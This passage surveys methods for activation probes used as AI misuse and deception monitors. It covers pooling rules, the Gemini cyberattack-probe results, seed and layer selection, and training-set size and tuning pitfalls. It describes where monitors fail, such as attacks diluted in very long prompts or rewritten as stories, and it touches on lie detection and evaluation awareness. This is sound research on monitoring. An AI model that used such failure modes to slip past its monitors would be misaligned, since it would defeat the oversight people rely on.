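Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. A second trained vector $q$ gives each token a weight $a_t$, and the weights add up to 1:

$$S_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

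This attention is part of the probe and separate from the attention steps inside the network. Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own $q$ and $w$, and add up their results. If the weights come from the scores $s_t$ themselves, researchers call the rule softmax pooling. A monitor can apply attention pooling while a model is still writing, because the top and bottom of the fraction are both running sums. Kramár and colleagues show that the computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

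For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. But taking the maximum score and scoring the coordinate-wise maximum of the activations can give different results, and papers call both operations "max pooling". *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum of each coordinate and then scores the resulting vector. For example, with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the activations $(4, 4)$ and $(1, 0)$ score 0 and 1, so the maximum score is 1. Their coordinate-wise maximum is $(4, 4)$, which scores 0.

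### One harmful token in a long text

Suppose one harmful token scores 10 and every other token in the text scores 0. For attention pooling, suppose that $q \cdot h_t$ is also 10 at the harmful token and 0 elsewhere. If the harmful token is not the last one, the rules give these scores:

| Pooling rule | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
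| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Rolling window of 10 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | 9.57 | 0.24 |

Mean pooling misses the harmful token in both texts. Attention pooling detects it in the shorter text but misses it in the longer one. The harmful token has $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of any other token, which is enough to outweigh 999 other tokens but far too little to outweigh 899,999. Training on longer texts could produce a larger $q$, but training on short texts does little to increase $q$ because a smaller value already works.

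The maximum has the opposite weakness. Suppose that one harmless token in 100,000 happens to score above the alarm threshold, perhaps because the word "exploit" appears in a code comment. If these accidents are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless text is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{T}$$

which is 1% for 1,000 tokens and 99.99% for 900,000. With a threshold of 5, a single stray score of 6 sets off the maximum, while a ten-token window containing it averages only 0.6. The window still responds strongly to a harmful passage, since ten neighbouring tokens that each score 10 have an average of 10.

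### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their 3,175 training examples included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, but no long texts. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in their accelerators' memory, and training on such prompts cost 22 times as much.

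The long test prompts consisted of short requests with related code repositories attached. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Removing 1,711 long attacks whose requests matched the training data left 436.

For each design, they trained probes from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest weighted validation error, using the weights given earlier, which penalise false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. They set the alarm threshold by the same rule. The validation data contained only short attacks and short prompts unrelated to coding, whereas the short harmless prompts in the test set were all about coding. The test therefore measured how well both the probe and its threshold worked on new kinds of text.

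The linear probes score activations directly. The other designs first pass each activation through a small MLP with two layers of 100 units. These are the main results, in percent:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless texts | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 70.48 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 2.95 | 8.63 |
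| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 2.40 | 3.53 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0 | 43.97 | 0.8 | 21.93 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.14 | 7.61 | 38.14 |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.41 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.76 | 1.72 | 11.28 | 2.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 3.33 | 2.38 |

The selected probe uses attention weights inside windows of ten tokens and takes the highest-scoring window. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and settled on one that combines the maximum and minimum over tokens. That design had an advantage the selected probe lacked, because candidates in the search were scored partly on long texts.

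The first two rows show most clearly where the signal was. Both probes are trained the same way, but the first averages over the whole prompt, while the second keeps a running average in which the newest token has half the weight and reports the highest value that average reaches. This change adds no capacity, yet the share of long attacks missed fell from 99.13% to 1.73%. A linear probe could therefore already detect the attack at a few tokens, and averaging over the whole prompt had diluted the signal. The same explanation fits the fall from 87.88% with plain attention to 3.03% with rolling windows, since both designs have an MLP and learned weights.

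The MLP and the attention weights may have contributed more to reducing false alarms. The linear probe with the moving average fired on 75.41% of harmless conversations about security, and the selected probe fired on 11.48%. The published results include no linear probe with rolling-window attention, so they don't separate the effect of the MLP from that of better weighting. This hardly matters for a monitor, but it would matter to anyone citing the result as evidence of how Gemini represents attacks.

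The long-attack test was fairly small. The published miss rates, except the one for the probe trained on long texts, are all multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the test used 231 attacks and that the selected probe missed seven. The selected probe also missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

The weighted error can be low even when a probe misses most long attacks. Plain attention scores 3.53% because it raises few false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues reduce the weight on a missed attack from 5 to 1, its error is 0.94%, close to the selected design's 0.88%, although it misses 92.21% of long attacks and the selected design misses 9.96%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the requests itself, has the lowest error under the original weights (2.04%) but a higher error than both of these probes under the new ones (1.32%).

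Sending the selected probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Architecture and seed

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random seeds, so the effect of the starting point can be compared with the effect of the design. Across ten designs, choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss instead of the one with the median validation loss reduced test loss (the weighted error, written as a fraction) by a median of 0.003 and a mean of 0.008.

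Probe design made a larger difference than the choice of seed. The paper's text gives median test losses across seeds of 0.064 for the mean-pooled linear probe and 0.025 for the best design, a gap of 0.039. The lowest median in its table of seed results is 0.027, which would make the gap 0.037. The paper describes the gap as 13 times the gain from choosing a seed, which is correct for the median gain, but it is only about five times the average gain.

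The choice of seed matters more than these gains suggest. The best of the 100 seeds on the test set would have reduced the loss by about 0.021 on average, but identifying it requires the test labels. Performance on short validation prompts evidently does little to predict which probes will do well on long texts. For one of the ten designs, the seed chosen on validation data did slightly worse than the median seed. Designs that take a maximum varied the most across seeds, while the mean-pooled linear probe hardly varied, as expected for a convex training problem.

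The experimenters repeated the selection on resampled sets of seeds to account for luck in the choice of seed. The selected design beat plain attention in more than 99.6% of the repetitions and the linear baselines in all of them. It beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51%, so those two were level.

The linear baseline may have been poorly trained. In a second experiment, on public datasets and Google's open Gemma-2 9B model, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes. If the linear probe on Gemini had the same problem, part of the 0.039 gap reflects poor training. Better training would not remove the dilution, though, because a mean over 900,000 tokens shrinks any isolated signal.

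### The best rule depends on the test

The ranking also changes in the second experiment, which uses datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news, with training and test examples from the same source. Across the nine datasets in the detailed results, plain attention and the AlphaEvolve design both had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for rolling-window attention and 0.951 for logistic regression. The design that missed 87.88% of long attacks on Gemini was therefore among the best when the test data resembled the training data.

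*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested its own version of the rolling-window attention probe on conversations about biological and chemical weapons. It measured log-space AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the lowest rates more weight. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 93.41% on one biology test and 19.58% on another, where softmax pooling scored 53.53%. In the second test, both the harmful and the harmless conversations were about biology, so dangerous-sounding terms were probably common in both.

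He and colleagues blame rules that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their alternative averages the $K$ highest windows instead of taking only the highest:

$$S_{\text{top-}K} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar{s}_t$$

where $\bar{s}_t$ is the average score in the window ending at token $t$ and $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest windows. They use eight windows of 16 tokens each, and during training they also penalise uneven scores on harmless texts. The full method scored 68.29% on the difficult biology test.

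The new pooling rule accounts for less of the improvement than that figure might suggest. On the chemistry tests, using the top eight windows instead of softmax weighting across windows raised the score for Llama from 78.93% to 80.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.83 points. The gain for Qwen3-8B was clearer, from 73.45% to 75.52%, with a standard deviation below one point. Simpler mean, softmax or attention probes usually scored highest on six more general tests of whether a conversation had high stakes, where the texts averaged about 300 tokens. Overlapping windows also tend to score high together, so the top eight can all come from one short passage.

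Pooling usually matters less for short texts. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of text in three language models, nearly always using passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule, one of a group based on windows, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. These averages include six properties on which every rule scored above 0.90 and others on which every rule was near chance. On the six properties of intermediate difficulty, the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113. The last token's average varied by 0.026 between models, compared with 0.008 for the best rule. Changing how the direction was constructed from the activations moved the AUROC by about 0.15, far more than the average effect of pooling.

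Other studies disagree about which rule is best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* got its best results from the last token for environmental content and from the maximum across tokens for social and governance content. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on one Llama model and concluded that the best choice depends on the behaviour and the data.

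That study also shows why the experimenter has to decide which tokens to pool. In its data on high-stakes requests, 53% of the tokens in a training example were formatting markers that were identical in every example. The experimenters removed these markers because they diluted the average. In the data on deception, the instructions call the assistant either "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe that read them could get the label from the wording. The experimenters therefore applied the probe only to the assistant's reply.

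### One position or many

A probe that reads more tokens can improve for several reasons. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out that if a mean over all tokens does better than the last token, the useful information may come from one part of the text or from a combination of several parts. The probe may also have more weights to fit.

In one common set-up, the mean contains nothing that the last token lacks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers pairs of inputs that make the same claim and end in either "Yes" or "No". In a left-to-right model, the activations at all earlier tokens are identical within a pair. If the input has $L$ tokens, subtracting one mean from the other leaves

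$$\bar{h}^{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}^{\text{no}} = \frac{1}{L}\left(h_L^{\text{yes}} - h_L^{\text{no}}\right)$$

Across 5,030 pairs, the study found that the two differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99999 (1 means the same direction). Mean pooling only divides by the length of the input, so if a probe does better with it, the improvement comes from information about length rather than about the claim.

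Boppana and colleagues report a much larger effect of reading many tokens. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict which of four answers DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, would eventually give to a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The probes had to make a prediction at every point in the model's reasoning, and the score averages their accuracy over all those points. These are the results for the best layer:

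| Probe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention, reading all tokens so far | 87.98 |
| Linear, reading one token | 31.85 |
| Attention, trained on random labels | 28.24 |

Guessing would be about 28% accurate. Results from a linear probe alone would have suggested that the answer can hardly be read from the activations until the model writes it down. With the attention probe, Boppana and colleagues could instead argue that on easy questions the model often settles on an answer long before one appears in its written reasoning.

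The gap most likely exists because the answer is readable at some tokens and not at others. The linear probe has to read it from whichever token comes next, including commas and filler words, while the attention probe can use a more informative earlier token. This takes little computation, because the attention probe still computes a weighted average of linear readings. But that average can combine weak evidence from many tokens, so the attention probe's success does not prove that the network represents the complete answer at any one token.

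The comparison leaves other explanations open. The linear probe might have done better if tuned separately, because both probes used the settings that worked best for the attention probe, whose own accuracy ranged from 25.5% to 87.98% depending on the learning rate and weight decay. A linear probe on the average of all tokens so far would have helped separate the benefit of seeing more tokens from the benefit of learned weights. Like other shuffled-label controls on whole texts, the random-label result doesn't show how much the probe computes itself. The probe's 67.77% accuracy without retraining on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, is better evidence that it learned something general.

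A third case involves no training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* took 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences between their last-token activations to get a direction. It then tested whether this direction separates benchmark questions from real conversations. In Nemotron-49B, a Llama-based model from Nvidia, scoring only the last token gave an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near 0.5 in all later ones. Averaging the scores over every token gave about 0.3 from the middle layers on, which is the backwards ranking described earlier.

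The two groups remain partly separable after the model's first few layers when the probe reads the average over tokens, although the last token alone would suggest that the model loses the distinction. The probe uses the same direction in both cases and wasn't fitted to the new tokens, so the information must lie in tokens before the last. It may not be information about being evaluated, because benchmark questions and real conversations also differ in wording and subject, and the reversed sign suggests that the direction picks up something else at those tokens. The study's control with random directions covers only the last token, so it doesn't show how easily an arbitrary direction would separate the averages.

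A direction found at one position may not work at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also fitted directions at the last token and then used them to score every token. Taking the maximum score was worse than reading the last token in every case. Taking the mean raised the AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, which was not statistically significant. The paper describes this as a failure to transfer between positions and notes that directions fitted on all tokens might have done better.

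A less accurate pooling method can yield a more useful direction. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), probes with mean pooling recognised combinations of colour and shape less accurately than probes with attention pooling, but their directions steered the models better than those of attention probes trained without regularisation. One plausible reason is that an attention probe can divide the task between $q$, which picks the tokens, and $w$, which scores them, so $w$ alone describes only part of what the probe has learned.

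### Layers and components

A probe can read one layer or several at once. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) predicted which steps in a model's mathematical reasoning were important, meaning the model could not reach the right answer without them. Their main probe averages the activations over the tokens in a step, joins the averages from all layers into one vector, and feeds it to an MLP with 128 hidden units. It was at least 80% accurate in five models.

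Nikankin and colleagues also trained probes on single layers, using either one token from each step (the first, middle or last) or the average over the step's tokens. Accuracy was similar across layers, and no single layer or position matched the full probe. They conclude that the information is distributed across the network. The similar accuracies show that it is not confined to a few layers. The extra accuracy from joining the layers is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because the full probe has many more weights and can average out noise in overlapping copies of the same information.

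They also ran the full probe on a network with random weights, where it was less accurate but still better than chance. The probe's size therefore doesn't explain its accuracy on the trained models, though it could still explain the smaller gap in accuracy between probing one layer and probing all of them. Compressing the joined activations to the size of a single layer before training the probe would make the comparison fairer.

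Differences in probe performance between layers can also come from how the probes were trained. Boppana and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model in which attention probes on a few layers could predict the answer early in the reasoning, while those on most layers failed. They suspect that probe training was unstable, since neighbouring layers should hold similar information.

Most probes read the residual stream, the running sum that the layers build up, but a probe can instead read what a layer's attention or MLP step adds to it.

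He and colleagues compared probes that read the residual stream, the attention outputs or the MLP outputs, joined across all layers. On the chemistry tests, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 12 points of log-space AUROC for Llama, 6.6 for Qwen and 10.9 for Gemma. On the biology tests, attention outputs were best for Llama and Gemma, beating the residual stream by 1.5 and 2.4 points, and MLP outputs were best for Qwen, by 3.6. They chose the component for each domain by its performance, which may overstate the winner's advantage if they used the test data to choose.

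These gains are best understood as a difference in how easily this kind of probe can extract the information. The pooling rule and the number of inputs are the same for every component, so the gains don't come from reading more tokens or from a more powerful probe. They also don't show that the stream lacks the information, because a linear probe that reads the stream at every layer can recover what one layer added by subtracting the stream before that layer from the stream after it, although it cannot split the difference into its attention and MLP parts. But to use a small addition, the probe needs large weights of opposite sign on two nearly identical vectors, and a probe trained with small steps and early stopping may never reach them. Reading the components directly removes that difficulty and keeps the attention and MLP parts separate.

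## Training data, tuning and selection

Two experimenters can use the same probe form, layer and pooling rule and still report different scores because one trained on more examples, searched more settings or chose the final version by a different rule. Jin and Rinard (2024) noted in *Latent Causal Probing* that the effect of the training procedure on probing results had received little attention. Several newer studies measure parts of this effect.

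### Perfect training accuracy by chance

Suppose an experimenter has 500 labelled texts, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates. Write the labels as $y_i = +1$ or $-1$. A linear probe fits all of them perfectly if its weights satisfy

$$w \cdot h_i = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 500.$$

Fitting a linear probe exactly to 500 labelled activations, each with 4,096 dimensions, means solving 500 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which are the probe's weights. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible set of labels, even random ones. The probe can therefore reach perfect training accuracy whether or not the activations encode the property it is trained to predict.

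A linear probe is no longer guaranteed to fit any set of labels once there are more examples than adjustable numbers. With two weights and a constant, it can fit any labels on three points that don't lie on a line. With a fourth point it can fail, as it did on XOR, although it still fits 14 of the 16 possible labellings of those four points. In general, unless the points are specially aligned, a probe with $d$ weights and a constant can fit any labels on $d+1$ points, and it can fit more than half of all labellings until the number of points reaches $2(d+1)$. For 4,096 coordinates, that threshold is 8,194 examples, which is more than many probing studies have.

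The same equations also have infinitely many solutions. They all give the same outputs on the training texts but can give different outputs on new ones. Which solution the probe learns depends on the penalty on large weights and on when training stops.

A probe trained on too few examples can also miss information that is there. *Before the Choice* (2026) probes 5,376-dimensional activations and includes a control for whether the probe can detect known content. The control score was 0.394 with about 218 training examples, 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. With only 218 examples, an experimenter could have wrongly concluded that the activations lacked the information.

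### A few positives and many negatives

Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary transcripts and only a handful of bad ones. They could discard most of the ordinary transcripts to balance the classes, or keep them all. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared the two options in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026, first presented at a 2025 workshop).

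One task was to detect spam among company emails using Gemma-2-9B's activations, with 1,750 negatives available. The other was to detect dishonest answers using Llama-3.3-70B's activations, with 340 negatives. The test sets were balanced, and results are averages over ten random splits. The loss for the linear probes gave the rare class more weight. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, giving the two classes equal total weight makes each positive count 350 times as much as a negative.

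The table shows the gain from keeping all the negatives, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives a probe detects at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
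| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, probably because the probe can learn from them where ordinary activations lie and how much they vary. The benefit did not carry over to text messages, where recall fell. Monitors could have the same problem, since the negatives collected before deployment may not resemble later traffic.

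Tyagi and Heimersheim use fixed settings for their main results, because someone with only three positive examples could not set any aside for validation. They also removed examples for which the model could not give the right answer, which makes both tasks easier than real monitoring.

One of their designs requires no training by optimisation. It averages the positive activations to get $\bar a^+$ and the negative ones to get $\bar a^-$, then scores a new activation $x$ by

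$$\cos(x, \bar a^+) - \cos(x, \bar a^-),$$

where cos is the cosine similarity. With one positive example, $\bar a^+$ is just that example, so everything peculiar to it enters the score.

This probe did worse when Tyagi and Heimersheim added synthetic positive emails, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after reading the real ones. They suspect that the synthetic emails were too alike and pulled the average towards them. Across the five best designs, adding one synthetic email for each real one raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Using synthetic emails to increase the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the average result worse, although probes on sparse-autoencoder features, described below, kept improving.

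### How many test examples a comparison needs

A small test set makes it hard to tell two probes apart. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same examples, ignores every example on which both are right or both are wrong. If $b$ examples are right only under probe A and $c$ only under probe B, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose A is two points more accurate on 1,000 texts. With $b = 60$ and $c = 40$, the statistic is 4.0, which is just significant. With $b = 160$ and $c = 140$, the accuracy gap is the same but the statistic is only 1.3. How often the two probes disagree therefore matters as much as the gap.

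The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. *On the data requirements of probing* estimated power by drawing many test sets of each size and counting how often McNemar's test was significant. GloVe, used in the second comparison, is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

| Comparison | Accuracy gap on 16,384 test sentences | Test sentences needed |
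|---|---|---|
| BERT against a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | 14.9 points | 256 |
| BERT against GloVe, for past or present tense | 3.2 points | 4,096 (1,024 were too few) |
| Logistic regression against a small MLP, for swapped words | 1.3 points | More than 16,384 |

The study treats the last comparison as having no real difference, though a small one could produce the same result. The same two probes could be distinguished on another task, predicting sentence length.

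*On the data requirements of probing* also offers a formula for choosing the training-set size from a pilot study. The required number of examples is inversely proportional to the square of the expected gap, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. Because gaps measured in pilots are noisy, the recommendation for comparing BERT with GloVe ranged from about 158,000 training sentences to 4.6 million, depending on the pilot. About 16,000 were enough in practice, so the formula's recommendations are safe but can be far larger than necessary.

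### The penalty on large weights

When a linear probe can separate its training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution. If the weights $w$ separate the classes, the weights $10w$ also separate them and give a lower loss. For example, a correctly classified example has a loss of 0.31 if its score is 1, and 0.00005 if its score is 10. The optimiser can keep enlarging the weights forever, so the reported probe depends on when training stopped. With a penalty on $\lVert w \rVert^2$, enlarging the weights eventually adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so a best solution exists.

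In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the strength of the penalty affects accuracy. They trained logistic regression on every layer of six language models for six yes-or-no properties, once with the penalty tuned on validation data and once with it fixed by a formula. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.52 points on average over layers, and by 3.08 points at the best layer. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised average accuracy from 66.3% to 74.0% on hate speech, but only from 93.4% to 93.5% on statements about cities.

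Tuning also made the probe's direction more reproducible. The experimenters retrained each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time. The median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without.

The three-point gain from tuning the penalty is large enough to change which method appears better. At the best layer, Gaussian Concept Subspace, a competing method that represents a concept by a distribution of directions, averaged 84.9%, while logistic regression averaged 83.6% with the fixed penalty and 86.6% with the tuned one. A paper that compared the new method only with untuned logistic regression would have reported an improvement of 1.3 points, even though tuned logistic regression is 1.7 points ahead.

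### When the best setting is at the edge of the grid

Most experimenters tune by grid search, trying every combination of a few values for each setting. They can conclude that a value is best only if the results get worse on both sides of it.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained lie-detecting probes on a dataset of about 163,000 transcripts. For each probe design they tried four learning rates (the size of each training step), two schedules for changing the rate, two strengths of weight decay and up to two optimisers. That made 32 combinations for most designs and 16 for the linear probes. These are the best results on the activations of a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters:

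| Probe design | What it reads | Validation loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, one layer | 0.339 | 0.925 |
| MLP | One token, one layer | 0.241 | 0.956 |
| Early-fusion covariance | Many tokens, six layers | 0.066 | 0.997 |
| Axial (a small transformer) | Many tokens, six layers | 0.049 | 0.998 |

All four designs did best at 0.005, the highest learning rate tried, so the searches didn't go high enough to show where performance starts to fall. The two simple designs were clearly still improving. With a constant schedule and no weight decay, the linear probes' loss fell from 0.620 to 0.499, 0.442 and 0.339 as the learning rate increased. For 43 of the 48 combinations of settings tried on the simple designs, the best checkpoint was the last one, at the end of a single pass through the data.

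Hollinsworth and colleagues report all of this and say that a wider grid would probably have lowered the losses. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from unfinished training. Another part arises because the figures for the simple designs average six separate single-layer probes, whereas the final monitors combine the layers. The final monitors also trained for longer. The compute-heavy designs may well still be better, since they use far more of each transcript, but the table does not show by how much.

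This uncertainty is avoidable for the linear probe because its training problem is convex. A standard solver can find the best weights for a given penalty, with no learning rate to tune.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the winning settings on other models, which also carries some risk because the best settings may differ between models. When they repeated the search on two more models, the reused settings ranked first or second in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, an MLP on Kimi K3, the reused settings ranked sixth, with an AUROC of 0.917 against 0.946 for the best settings.

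### Sparse autoencoders against a stronger baseline

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature matches one understandable concept. If so, a probe trained on these features should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad data than one trained on raw activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They built each sparse-autoencoder probe by keeping the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the classes and training logistic regression on them. They also trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, including logistic regression and an MLP, and tried ten settings for each.

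They then simulated choosing a method without seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, first with only the raw-activation methods available and then with the sparse-autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the sparse-autoencoder probes had the highest validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding them also gave no meaningful average gain when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the sparse-autoencoder probes did no better when some training labels were wrong and worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

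An earlier report from Anthropic researchers had found a small advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes on one dataset. Its probes used the highest value each feature reached anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. They therefore tried the same pooling on a random sample of their datasets and counted how often the sparse-autoencoder probe won:

| Sparse-autoencoder probe | Baseline | Wins for the sparse autoencoder |
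|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last token and attention pooling on validation data | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent advantage in the second row came from reading the whole text while the baseline read only one token. When the baseline also read the whole text, the win rate fell by more than half. These percentages are based on small counts. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

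The earlier report had a baseline that took the maximum of each raw activation coordinate across all tokens, which worked poorly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. Taking the maximum suits a feature that is near zero except when its concept appears, but single activation coordinates rarely have a meaning of their own. Using the same pooling rule for both methods was therefore less fair than using a suitable rule for each.

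The 2025 comparison was not entirely fair either. It used layer 20 because the raw-activation methods did best there, which may favour those methods. It also shortlisted sparse autoencoders by their average test score, which may favour the autoencoders. Newer sparse autoencoder designs showed a slight upward trend, but it was not statistically significant.

### Choosing the layer on test data

Even if 32 layers were equally informative, their test scores would differ by chance. Suppose every layer has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the test scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 32 scores will then be about 0.84 on average. The errors in neighbouring layers' scores tend to be correlated, which reduces this overestimate but does not remove it.

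Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in networks that process recordings of brain activity from the scalp. They fitted logistic regression at each internal stage of six models and compared two rules for choosing the stage to report. If $M_s$ is the score at stage $s$ and $\hat s$ is the stage with the best validation score, the selection penalty is

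$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat s}^{\text{test}}.$$

Suppose three stages score 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72 on validation data and 0.71, 0.69 and 0.75 on test data. An experimenter who selects by validation score picks the second stage and reports its test score of 0.69. Selecting by test score would mean picking the third stage and reporting 0.75, so the penalty for using validation scores is 0.06.

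Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and trained or random weights, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. Choosing on test data also changed conclusions about where information lies. In 9 of the 36 cases, some stage appeared to beat the model's output when the choice was made on test data, but scored more than 0.01 below the output when it was made on validation data. In another 11, an earlier stage still beat the output when the choice was made on validation data.

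The penalty can never be negative, and chance can raise it in two ways. The highest test score is usually too high, and the stage chosen on validation data may be a poor one. For one model tested on an Alzheimer's disease dataset, the best stage on the test set beat the output by 0.006, while the stage chosen on validation data scored 0.139 below the output. The dataset has only 157 five-second windows of recording for validation and 159 for testing, and the test windows come from four people. In two runs of another model on the same data, different stages were chosen because their validation scores were nearly tied, and the estimated benefit of training that model was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

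Choosing a layer on validation data therefore keeps the choice from biasing the reported score, but it does not make the choice reliable. Jeon and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all layers so that readers can see whether the chosen one stands out. Any choice made on test data biases the score in the same way, including the choice of seed, which the Gemini study examined separately from the choice of design.

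### Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy

An experimenter who never looks at the test data can still go wrong by using the wrong measure for selection. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from research on image classifiers that route information along different internal paths. Researchers train one probe to predict the classifier's mistakes from its confidence and another to predict them from its confidence and routing. If the second probe does better, they often conclude that routing contains information about mistakes that confidence lacks.

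To test this reasoning, Liang and colleagues built data for which the conclusion is false. They kept the real confidence and routing values but redrew the labels at random, with probabilities that depended only on confidence. Any apparent benefit from routing was therefore a false detection. MLP probes produced false detections in 308 of 600 tests, and linear probes produced none.

The MLPs came from a popular library that saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. The experimenters therefore trained probes for 100 passes and compared two checkpoints from each training run. There were 50 false detections in 120 tests at the checkpoints with the highest validation accuracy, and none at those with the lowest log loss (the cross-entropy loss used to train probes).

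Log loss is a proper score, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. With a strictly proper score, any other report does worse. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and three probes give it different probabilities, all above one half:

| Reported probability | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 70% | 0.685 |
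| 0.70 | 70% | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.765 |

Accuracy depends only on which side of one half the probability falls, so it is the same for all three. Log loss is lowest for the true probability.

This difference caused the false detections. Accuracy stopped improving early for the probe that read only confidence. On average, the accuracy rule kept that probe's checkpoint from pass 18, when its probabilities were still poor, while log loss kept the one from pass 56. For the probe with routing, the two rules chose similar checkpoints, from passes 37 and 42. The accuracy rule therefore compared a half-trained baseline with a nearly fully trained probe, and the gap between them looked like information in the routing. Replacing the routing values with random noise had the same effect. In a second implementation, it produced 80 false detections in 120 tests under the accuracy rule and none under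 log loss.

Switching to log loss did not make the comparison sensitive. When Liang and colleagues planted a weak but real signal in the routing, the corrected comparison missed it in all 40 trials. Their permutation test, which reassigns routing values among images with similar outputs and retrains the probe each time, detected the signal in 21 of the 40 trials, but it relies on an estimate of how routing normally varies with the outputs.

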